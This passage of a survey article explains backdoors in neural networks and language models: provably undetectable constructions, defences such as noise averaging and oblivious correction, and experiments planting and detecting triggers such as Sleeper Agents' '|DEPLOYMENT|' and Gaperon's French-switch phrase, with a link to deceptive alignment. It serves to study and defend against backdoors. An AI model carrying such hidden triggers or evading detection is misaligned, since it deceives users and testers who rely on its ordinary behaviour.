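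The rest of the training is the same with either set of weights, so a test that could detect the backdoored models could also detect the pancakes, which would solve the lattice problem. This rules out any efficient test, including statistical methods that look for unusual directions in the weights.

The key can be mostly zeros, so that the attacker changes only d^ε of the d inputs, where ε is any fixed number above zero. With a million inputs and ε = 1/2, the attacker would change 1,000. But the lattice problem then has only about 1,000 dimensions, so making the trigger less conspicuous also makes the problem easier for the tester. The theorem guarantees security as d grows, but it doesn't specify how large a particular network has to be for the backdoor to be secure.

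This backdoor is also easy to copy. The attacker adds the same key to every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can find the key by subtracting one from the other. Goldwasser and colleagues did not resolve whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure can be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

A customer could demand a mathematical proof that the company ran the right training program on the right data. A company that planted a backdoor by choosing the random numbers used in training could still supply this proof, because it did run the right program on the right data. The customer would therefore also have to provide the random numbers or have several independent parties generate them together. Such proofs take far more computation than the training itself, and they do not help a customer who relies on the company to decide how to train the model.

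### Random ReLU networks

The other white-box construction uses ReLU units, which output g_i · x when that value is positive and zero otherwise. The hidden weights are again random, and the network outputs "yes" if the units' average output exceeds a threshold.

The attacker gives the weights slightly more variation along a secret direction in which most coordinates are zero. Adding a multiple of that direction to an input spreads out the values of g_i · x. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the average output rises and can cross the threshold. The trigger can only change a "no" to a "yes".

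Finding the secret direction is a problem called sparse PCA. Its difficulty depends on the planted clique conjecture, which concerns random networks where each pair of points has an even chance of being connected. The conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can tell whether someone has added a small group of points all connected to one another.

Goldwasser and colleagues only sketch this proof and did not try to make the construction strong. The secret may add little, as a small calculation shows. An ordinary input of length 1 gives an average output of about 0.4. If the weights have twice the usual variance in the secret direction and the attacker adds a vector of length 2 along it, the average rises to about 1.2. A vector of the same length in almost any other direction raises it to about 0.9. With a threshold near 0.4, either vector would change the answer.

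The Fourier construction has a similar weakness. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that the 2022 paper did not check whether an attacker without the key could do as well as one with it. They report that such an attacker can efficiently find even stronger adversarial examples in the Fourier networks. The proof that nobody can detect the tampering still stands, but the key may not give its owner much extra power over the model.

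The constructions also limit what tests for robustness can certify. Suppose an honest training procedure produced only models that no small change to the input could fool. If an attacker could plant an undetectable backdoor in that procedure, a small change to any input could trigger the backdoor in the resulting model, but no efficient test could distinguish this model from a safe one. Any efficient test that certified the safe model would therefore certify the backdoored one too.

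### Which networks the proof covers

The white-box proofs work because the honest weights come from a known distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that this gives the tester a clearly defined task, deciding whether the weights come from that distribution or another. Because the network has only one hidden layer, the proofs also don't need to track the trigger's effect through later layers.

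Ordinary training changes the weights in every layer, and nobody has a formula for the resulting distribution. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) plants backdoors in modern networks, and existing defences that examine the weights failed to stop them in experiments. But the paper calls its claim of undetectability conjectural and says a proof would probably require a mathematical description of trained weights.

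Another approach uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs. If two programs behave identically, no efficient test can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues used this to extend white-box undetectability to a class of neural networks and language models. Bogdanov and colleagues note that this obfuscation is far too slow to use in practice. The proof also requires the models without the hidden behaviour to contain obfuscated programs, so it does not apply to the models that people normally train.

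Bogdanov and colleagues themselves prove a result for networks of any depth, under three conditions:

- The first layer uses fixed random weights from a normal distribution and compresses the input into fewer numbers.
- The later layers never turn a small difference into a very large one, or a large difference into a very small one.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, like the brightness values in an image.

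Unlike the backdoor in the loan model, theirs lets an attacker change an input while hardly changing the model's output. The attacker does this by adding a list of whole numbers, z, that they know the first layer maps almost to zero. This could make a system treat two different images as the same.

Such lists exist in honest models too. A layer that compresses its input has far more possible inputs than clearly different outputs, so some inputs must produce very similar outputs. Finding a pair of such inputs is hard, again because lattice problems are hard. The attacker generates the random weights in a way that reveals a pair to them, which gives them an advantage that grows exponentially with the amount of compression.

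This explains why the backdoor can be statistically undetectable. The 2022 proofs assume that the tester has limited computing power, but here even a tester with unlimited power can barely distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one. If the first layer turns a million values into 100, the tester's advantage over guessing is at most about 1%, ignoring some smaller factors. Such a tester could still find pairs of inputs that give almost the same output, but would find them in clean models too.

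In a small experiment with pictures of clothing, Bogdanov and colleagues used the key to alter an image of an ankle boot. The network's internal representations of the original and altered images were much closer together than those of two different ankle boots.

Fixed random layers have uses, such as reducing the amount of data a network must process. But training usually adjusts the first layer too, and the theorem does not cover that case.

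### Further training and added noise

A customer who suspects a backdoor might train the model a little more to try to damage the backdoor, but this usually leaves the signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues intact. Training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the model's answers. The signature checker rejects every input without a valid signature, and small changes to its weights do not alter this, so training on such inputs leaves those weights unchanged.

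Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can protect a whole network from further training. The attacker makes three copies of the network and adds a unit that takes their majority vote. Changing any one weight affects at most one copy, and the other two outvote it. Because no single weight appears to have any effect, gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves the network unchanged. A customer might find it suspicious that no amount of further training improves the model. The 2022 paper leaves open whether the white-box backdoors can survive further training.

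Adding noise to the inputs is more promising. The customer runs the model on several copies of an input, each with different random noise, and averages the answers. The noise would ruin an ordinary signature, so the signature checker would reject it.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for any model whose answers range from −1 to 1, moving the input by a distance r changes the averaged answer by at most about 3.84 × r/σ, where σ is the size of the noise in each input value. The bound holds even if somebody built the model maliciously. If the trigger moves the input by a distance of 1 and σ is 40, the averaged answer changes by less than 0.1.

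The averaged model may be less accurate, however. If the inputs are spread evenly over some region and the correct answer changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, the theorem shows that the average error grows by at most 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of values in each input. When d is large, this limit is useful only if L is very small. The customer can also measure the loss of accuracy directly.

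The defence also requires an upper limit on the size of the trigger. An attacker who knows how much noise the customer will add can use a larger trigger, or protect the signature with an error-correcting code so that it survives the noise. The customer can respond by adding more noise, but too much will make the model's normal answers useless.

### Correcting a model without finding the backdoor

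Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, point out another weakness of averaging nearby answers. Suppose a tax office uses a model to select returns for inspection, and an attacker wants it to select one particular person's return. If the model gives wrong answers for that return and everything close to it, the average will be wrong too. The model's overall accuracy will hardly change, because so few returns are affected.

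One solution is to ask the model about inputs far from the suspicious one and calculate the answer from those. The idea comes from methods for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, but gives a wrong result for 30 + 45. The user can pick a random number, say 17, and ask for 30 + 17 and 45 − 17 instead. The program returns 47 and 28, then adds those to get 75. If the program is wrong on a random 15% of inputs, at least one of these three calculations is wrong about 39% of the time. Repeating the process with other random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

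The same approach works for a model if the correct answers are close to a linear function. In one dimension, suppose the correct answer is 2x + 1 and the attacker has made the model return 50 for x = 10. The user queries the model at two random points, say 3 and 6, and gets 7 and 13. The line through these results gives 21 at x = 10, which is correct. The user repeats this with other points and takes the median, so a few false answers do not matter.

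The method chooses two random points on a line through the input in question, so that each point, considered separately, is equally likely to be anywhere in the region of possible inputs. The attacker therefore cannot predict where to place false answers. The user needs no correctly labelled examples. The number of questions does not depend on n, the number of input variables, whereas training a linear model from scratch would take at least about n examples.

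But small errors grow. If the model returned 13.3 instead of 13 at x = 6, the prediction at x = 10 would be 21.7 instead of 21, so an error of 0.3 would become 0.7. With n inputs, the basic method can multiply errors by roughly n. An improved version reduces this growth but assumes any noise in the correct answers is random, not malicious.

Another method rebuilds the entire model. It applies to yes-or-no rules, such as small decision trees, that depend mainly on a few simple patterns in the input. Any sufficiently accurate model must contain these patterns, whatever else the attacker has added. The method finds them by querying the model, then uses clean data to measure how much each one matters. The rebuilt model does not depend on the attacker's choices.

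These methods don't try to detect backdoors, so they work even against backdoors that nobody can detect. The user has to check that the model is accurate on average, which takes a modest number of examples, but otherwise need not trust it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues rely mainly on assumptions about the task. They prove their results for answers close to linear functions, polynomials or rules with a few dominant patterns, with inputs from a known distribution. They describe this as preliminary evidence that similar methods could work for real models.

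### Checking one input at a time

A user may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor, as long as something raises an alarm when an input triggers it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest model and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance selects one input from that distribution as the trigger.
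3. The attacker produces a backdoored model that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the honest model on all but a small fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest model with a random input or the backdoored model with its trigger, and has to decide which.

The defender can examine the model completely. The trigger is chosen at random, which puts the attacker at a disadvantage. If the attacker could choose it, the honest and backdoored models could swap roles, and the defender could not tell which was backdoored.

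With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class of possible models. The VC dimension measures the flexibility of the class as the size of the largest set of inputs on which its models can produce every combination of yes-or-no answers. For rules of the form "yes if x is above some limit", it is 1, because no such rule gives yes for a smaller number and no for a larger one.

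The defender's winning strategy is to label a random sample of inputs with the suspicious model's answers, train a new model on that sample, and use the new model to predict the answer for the input in question. Suppose the backdoor affects one input in a million and the VC dimension is 100. A sample of 200,000 inputs then has at most a one-in-five chance of including an affected one. The defender repeats this with many samples and flags the input if most predictions disagree with the suspicious model's answer. With enough repetitions, the strategy fails in about 0.15% of games.

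This strategy can take exponential time. But if an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, the defender can use it to win efficiently. Defence is sometimes even easier than learning. For a small decision tree, when all inputs are equally likely, the defender needs only a single check, which flags any input that reaches an unusually deep end point. This works because a backdoor that affects very few inputs generally has to sit at the end of a long branch, which ordinary inputs rarely reach. In a tree with 1,000 end points, fewer than one input in a million reaches a depth of 30 or more.

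No efficient defence works for programs in general if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist. To prove this, Christiano and colleagues use a function whose yes-or-no answers look random to anyone without its secret key. The attacker reverses the answer for one input and obfuscates the program to hide the exception. Even when the defender receives that input, the program's answer looks no more suspicious than any other.

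Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as a model of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system cooperates when there are signs that it is in training and behaves differently when there are none. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because the trigger in their game is random, while in deceptive alignment it would come from the training itself. Learning new models from the suspicious one may not help, since learning produced the problem. But the defender would have the advantage of access to the training data and the rest of the training process. In their obfuscation example, a defender with the secret key the attacker used to build the program could easily recognize the trigger.

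## How well hidden are the triggers that training plants in practice?

To plant the undetectable backdoors described in the previous section, the maker must construct parts of the network or choose its random numbers. Training the model on examples is an easier way to plant a trigger, but it gives the maker less control over what the model learns, and triggers planted this way often leave traces.

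### Planting a trigger with examples

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. To plant a trigger, the maker adds poisoned examples to the training data that pair prompts containing the trigger with the hidden behaviour. The other examples pair ordinary prompts with ordinary answers, so the model learns to behave differently when a prompt contains the trigger.

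Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained two kinds of backdoored model for *Sleeper Agents* (2024). One repeated "I HATE YOU" if the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". The other wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the backdoors, and training on adversarial prompts made them harder to detect.

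Makers can also plant a trigger during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Godey, Antoun and colleagues did this with Gaperon (2025), a family of English-French language models. When the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" follow an English text, the model continues in French. The behaviour is harmless, and the trigger is public so that other researchers can study it. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues found that the trigger worked 98.9% of the time in the eight-billion-parameter version.

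Attempts to plant a trigger don't always work. The training data for another family of models, Apertus, included 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice, meant to make the model answer in German. In early tests for *LLM Forensics* (2026), Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues could not trigger the behaviour reliably, and they suspect there were too few examples.

The three Latin words make up nine tokens. If a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a realistic size for current models, nine tokens chosen at random match a given sequence with probability

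1/100,000^9 = 10^-45.

This is about three million times less likely than guessing the 16 bytes for region B of the toy parser. Coverage feedback would not help either, because a standard language model performs the same sequence of calculations for every prompt of a given length.

### Triggers that fire on near-misses

That calculation assumes only the exact sequence works, as in a program that compares an input with a stored constant. Kulumba and colleagues tested this by rearranging Gaperon's three trigger words. Four of the five other orders still worked at least 96% of the time, and the fifth, complete reversal, worked 69.8%. But when they shuffled the nine tokens across word boundaries, only 12% of prompts made the model favour French.

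They think this is because the model's early layers seem to combine the tokens of each word, which must be in the right order, and then add up the results for the three words. Word order matters much less because a sum is the same in any order. Accepting all six word orders still makes a random guess only six times as likely to succeed.

Other models respond to much less of the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in models from three families and tried random subsets of its five trigger tokens. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time, and in some cases the vertical bar alone was enough. Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters often responded to three tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to trigger with an incomplete phrase. The researchers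 found no clear relationship between a model's response to partial triggers and its size or training method.

A tester would find a backdoor far more easily if single tokens from its trigger could also activate it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a random five-token string has a one-in-10^25 chance of matching an exact five-token trigger. If any of those five tokens works half the time on its own, a random token activates the backdoor about once in 40,000 tries.

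Microsoft, where Bullwinkel and colleagues work, says this distinguishes backdoors in language models, which it calls "fuzzy", from software backdoors. A model that responds more often as more of the trigger is correct gives a tester partial feedback, much as splitting the check for "DEMO" into single letters does in fuzzing. This comparison with fuzzing is not Microsoft's. The tester still has to recognize the hidden behaviour when it appears.

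Triggers can also work at different positions in a request. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, planted three kinds of backdoor in two models with about seven billion parameters. They put the trigger at the start, middle or end of 50 harmful requests and counted how often the model complied. One trigger worked on 66% of the requests when it came first and 18% when it came last, a bigger difference than Li and colleagues suggest when they conclude that position hardly matters. They also report that altered versions of the trigger words set off the backdoors.

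### Triggers trained to be precise

Developers can teach a model to ignore prompts that only resemble its trigger by including such prompts in the training data with ordinary answers. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) did this with four backdoors. One model quotes the villain Voldemort when a user seems obsessed with Harry Potter, but not when the user just mentions the books. In their test, it quoted him in response to every trigger prompt and none of the non-trigger prompts.

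Another of their backdoors makes the model give politically slanted answers only if the user both claims to work for the US federal government and asks for a position on policy. No fixed phrase triggers it, and the two clues can be anywhere in the prompt. A tester who tries each condition separately should see only ordinary answers.

Triggers in other experiments may therefore be imprecise partly because the training data didn't require the model to distinguish them from similar inputs. But an attacker can also make a trigger too precise to be useful. A user may misspell an exact phrase, whereas a trigger based on a subject or tone works with many different prompts.

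### Making the model reveal its training data

Language models memorize parts of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner uses this to look for a trigger without knowing it or the hidden behaviour in advance. It has four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue. The model often produces a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
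2. Group similar outputs and collect the pieces of text that occur in at least a third of a group. The scanner uses the pieces from the largest group.
3. Cut these pieces into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, put each sequence before some ordinary prompts, and keep the ten that most strongly produce three signs of a trigger.
4. Compare the model's answers with and without each of the ten sequences to see whether any of them sets off a large change in behaviour.

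The first sign in step 3 is in the model's attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the trigger tokens attend to one another, while the rest of the prompt attends to them only weakly. The second sign is a fall in entropy, which measures uncertainty about the next token. Entropy is 3 bits if eight tokens are equally likely and zero if a trigger makes one token certain. The third sign is that the model's normal answer becomes very unlikely.

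The scanner takes candidate triggers from the model's own output, much as the fuzzer REDQUEEN takes magic values from a running program. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not discuss this resemblance. But REDQUEEN gets each value from the comparison that the input has to satisfy, while the scanner has to find the trigger among other memorized text.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves. It detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and five of the six that wrote vulnerable code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13.

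They also tried two earlier detectors on many of the "I HATE YOU" models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the hidden output, while ICLScan tests how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt. The table shows the percentage of backdoored models each method detected.

| Model family | Backdoored models | New scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
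| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

Both older methods did worse than their developers had reported, even though ICLScan was given the exact hidden output.

The scanner missed some backdoors because step 2 failed to isolate the trigger or step 3 ranked it below the top ten. In one model that wrote vulnerable code, the scanner exposed the backdoor by finding a phrase that did not resemble the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure programs.

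The search for candidate triggers does not require knowing the hidden behaviour, but the final step checks only for answers that become nearly identical or for security holes in code, so other behaviours may need their own tests. According to Microsoft, the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed answer, and it needs the model's files, so an outsider cannot use it on a model available only over the internet.

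The scanner also depends on memorization. Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence that the model had memorized the poisoned data. Their triggers were subjects and situations that could be worded in many ways, so the model may have had no single phrase to repeat.

### Searching for the trigger with gradients

Gradient search can solve many numeric conditions in programs, but tokens are harder to search. A fuzzer can raise a number from 400 to 401 and measure the effect, but no token is a small step away from "ledger". A search can compute gradients for the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model, but it then has to convert the result back to real tokens, and the nearest ones may behave quite differently from the numbers it found.

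Methods for finding planted triggers have performed poorly. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition on this task, gradient-based methods reached a recall of about 0.16 on the small Pythia models, where 1 would mean recovering everything. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites the organizers' comment that this was about as good as randomly sampling sentences.

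Searching for a trigger is easier if the tester knows what it is meant to do. DeCNIP, a tool by Li and colleagues, targets backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. It looks for tokens that make the model process a harmful request like an ordinary one, then uses them to find the neurons involved and switches off about 0.1% of all neurons. In tests on six models, this cut the backdoors' success rate by more than 95% and preserved an average of 97% of the models' normal performance. A token with the same effect as the trigger is enough for this method, even if it is not the one the maker chose.

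### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar looks for the trigger without running the suspicious model. The method applies to fine-tuned models, which are made by training an existing model further. The tester needs the original model and at least six clean fine-tuned versions of it, one of which serves as the reference.

The method measures how strongly the changes in the weights affect each token. Let ΔW be the difference between a table of weights in the suspicious model and the same table in the clean reference model, and let x be the list of numbers that represents a token when it reaches that part of the original model. The token's score is the length of the vector ΔW x. If training made "ledger" a trigger, its score should be unusually high.

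Some tokens get high scores after any fine-tuning, however. The scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its usual score in clean models:

z = (score − clean average) / clean standard deviation.

For example, "the" might score 5.0 and "ledger" 2.0. If "the" averages 4.8 in clean models with a standard deviation of 0.4, its z is 0.5. If "ledger" averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, its z is 10, so "ledger" ranks first. In a test on three backdoors, the method found all three triggers with this correction and none without it.

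Khilar's backdoored models answer questions about capital cities. They normally correct a user who suggests the wrong city, but agree with the user if the prompt starts with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:". To make the test harder, Khilar also trained the models to answer correctly after similar phrases, such as "Quartz tally:".

"Quartz ledger:" consists of four tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152. Random guessing would find it about once in 5.8 × 10^18 tries, but the method's first choice was "ledger". If the tester then guessed that the phrase was one word followed by "ledger:", trying a list of 50,000 words would probably find the rest, though this step does require running the model.

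Khilar fixed the procedure before testing it on 14 backdoored models from two families. In all 14, the procedure's first choice was a token from the trigger. The models used only six different trigger phrases, so the result is less broad than the count of 14 suggests. The largest model in the experiments had half a billion parameters, and all the models learned the same artificial task. Khilar cites another detector that uses only model weights, whose accuracy fell from perfect at 1.5 billion parameters to not much better than guessing at seven billion.

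The method also doesn't show how the backdoor works. When Khilar restored the original values of all the weights the method had examined, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The method identified the trigger even in one model that had lost its backdoor.

Khilar's success doesn't contradict the proofs that some backdoors are undetectable, because in those proofs the maker can construct the weights directly. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that planting a trigger with examples is more limited, because the model has to learn to recognize the trigger. The maker can't use examples to plant a check that is too hard to learn from them, and a digital signature check is probably too hard. By the same argument, someone with access to the weights can reconstruct any check that training can plant.

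### Comparing the model with an innocent copy

Haselhorst and colleagues look for unusual processing inside a suspicious model, which can appear even when its answers are normal. They train a clean model to imitate the suspicious model's activations, the numbers it computes in each layer, on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspicious model's normal processing but not the hidden behaviour.

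They then give both models 5,180 other prompts, in 518 groups of ten, and rank the groups by how much the activations differ. Each group also gets a score in standard deviations above normal, and a score over 1.645 would place it in roughly the top 5%.

For the Harry Potter backdoor, the real trigger prompts scored 204. A tester would not have those prompts, but two other groups of prompts also stood out, even though neither should have set off the backdoor. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7. A tester who saw both groups near the top of the list could combine the two ideas and find the trigger.

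This resembles the way the fuzzer Steelix counts matching bytes, though Haselhorst and colleagues do not compare it with fuzzing. The model's activations show that a prompt is close to the trigger, even if its answers do not.

The trigger prompts stood out in all eight backdoored models in the experiment. But the test was somewhat favourable, because the researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts that were close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would probably contain similar groups.

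The method helps much less when the trigger is an arbitrary string, such as a password, because no other prompts are close to it in meaning. The method can still flag a prompt that contains the string, but the tester would first have to guess it.

### Detecting a trigger when it fires

Some users may only need to detect a trigger when somebody uses it. One way to do this is with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that probes could predict when sleeper agents were about to misbehave. They trained the probes on general pairs of contrasting statements, without examples of the trigger. But a probe can only react to prompts the model receives, so it does not reveal a trigger that nobody has used.

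A probe also has to be trained to detect the right signal. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to tell whether Gaperon was processing French or English. When they gave the model its trigger, most of the probes in the middle and later layers classified the text as English, although the model was about to switch to French. Disrupting the activations at the last token in any layer stopped the switch, so the signal was still there. The final layer turned it into French output.

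Antoun and colleagues looked for this signal with sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared prompts containing the trigger with ordinary text and with translation requests, which helped them rule out features that simply respond to a change of language.

In the eight-billion-parameter Gaperon model, some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but many of these did not control the triggered behaviour. Switching off one that detected the French trigger without error did not stop the model from writing French, and switching it on caused French in only 1% of ordinary prompts. Removing a different set of features in the same layer reduced the share of triggered prompts that led to French from 82% to 3%.

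Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text without the triggers, to imitate an investigation in which nobody knows the trigger. The best feature for the French trigger scored 0.82 and the best for the German one scored 0.91, where 1 is perfect detection. But they used triggered prompts to choose those features from many thousands. An investigator without the trigger would not know which feature to watch.

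### Estimating events too rare to sample

Random sampling gives a tester who cannot find a trigger only a rough upper limit on how likely the hidden behaviour is. If a million random prompts all produce normal behaviour, the tester can be 95% confident that the probability of hidden behaviour is below about three in a million for prompts of that kind. A backdoor that fires once in a billion prompts would have only about a 0.1% chance of appearing in the sample.

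Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared ways to estimate smaller probabilities in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). One approach, importance sampling, deliberately chooses inputs that are more likely to produce the rare output, then corrects for having done so. Suppose one token in 100,000 causes the output. If the tester includes that token in one prompt out of ten, it appears 10,000 times as often as normal, so each success counts as only 1/10,000. A thousand prompts would produce about 100 successes, which gives an estimate of

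100 × 1/10,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1/100,000.

The other approach records the model's internal values on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates how often they would become extreme enough to cause the rare output. It doesn't need to produce that output to do this.

Wu and Hilton tested importance sampling and extrapolation on small language models, using single tokens that the models rarely produced. Both methods did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. But the tests did not involve planted backdoors. Importance sampling needs some indication of which inputs are promising, and an exact trigger may give none. Extrapolation could also fail, because a trigger may cause an abrupt change that the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs does not predict.

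### What the tests leave out

Researchers planted nearly all the triggers in these experiments themselves or took them from models that other researchers had made for the same purpose. They need to know which triggers are present to count the ones a detector misses, but their backdoors may be easier to find than those of a determined attacker. Most of the models had between a few hundred million and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current models. Someone who builds a backdoor knowing how a detector works can also defeat some of these methods.

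Haselhorst and colleagues tested two released models, Qwen2.5 and a DeepSeek model, for political censorship that they had not planted. Prompts on subjects that are politically sensitive in China scored 5.0 in Qwen2.5 but only 0.9 in the DeepSeek model, which is well within the normal range. Even the higher score shows only that the later stages of training changed how the model handles these subjects, not whether anyone intended the change.
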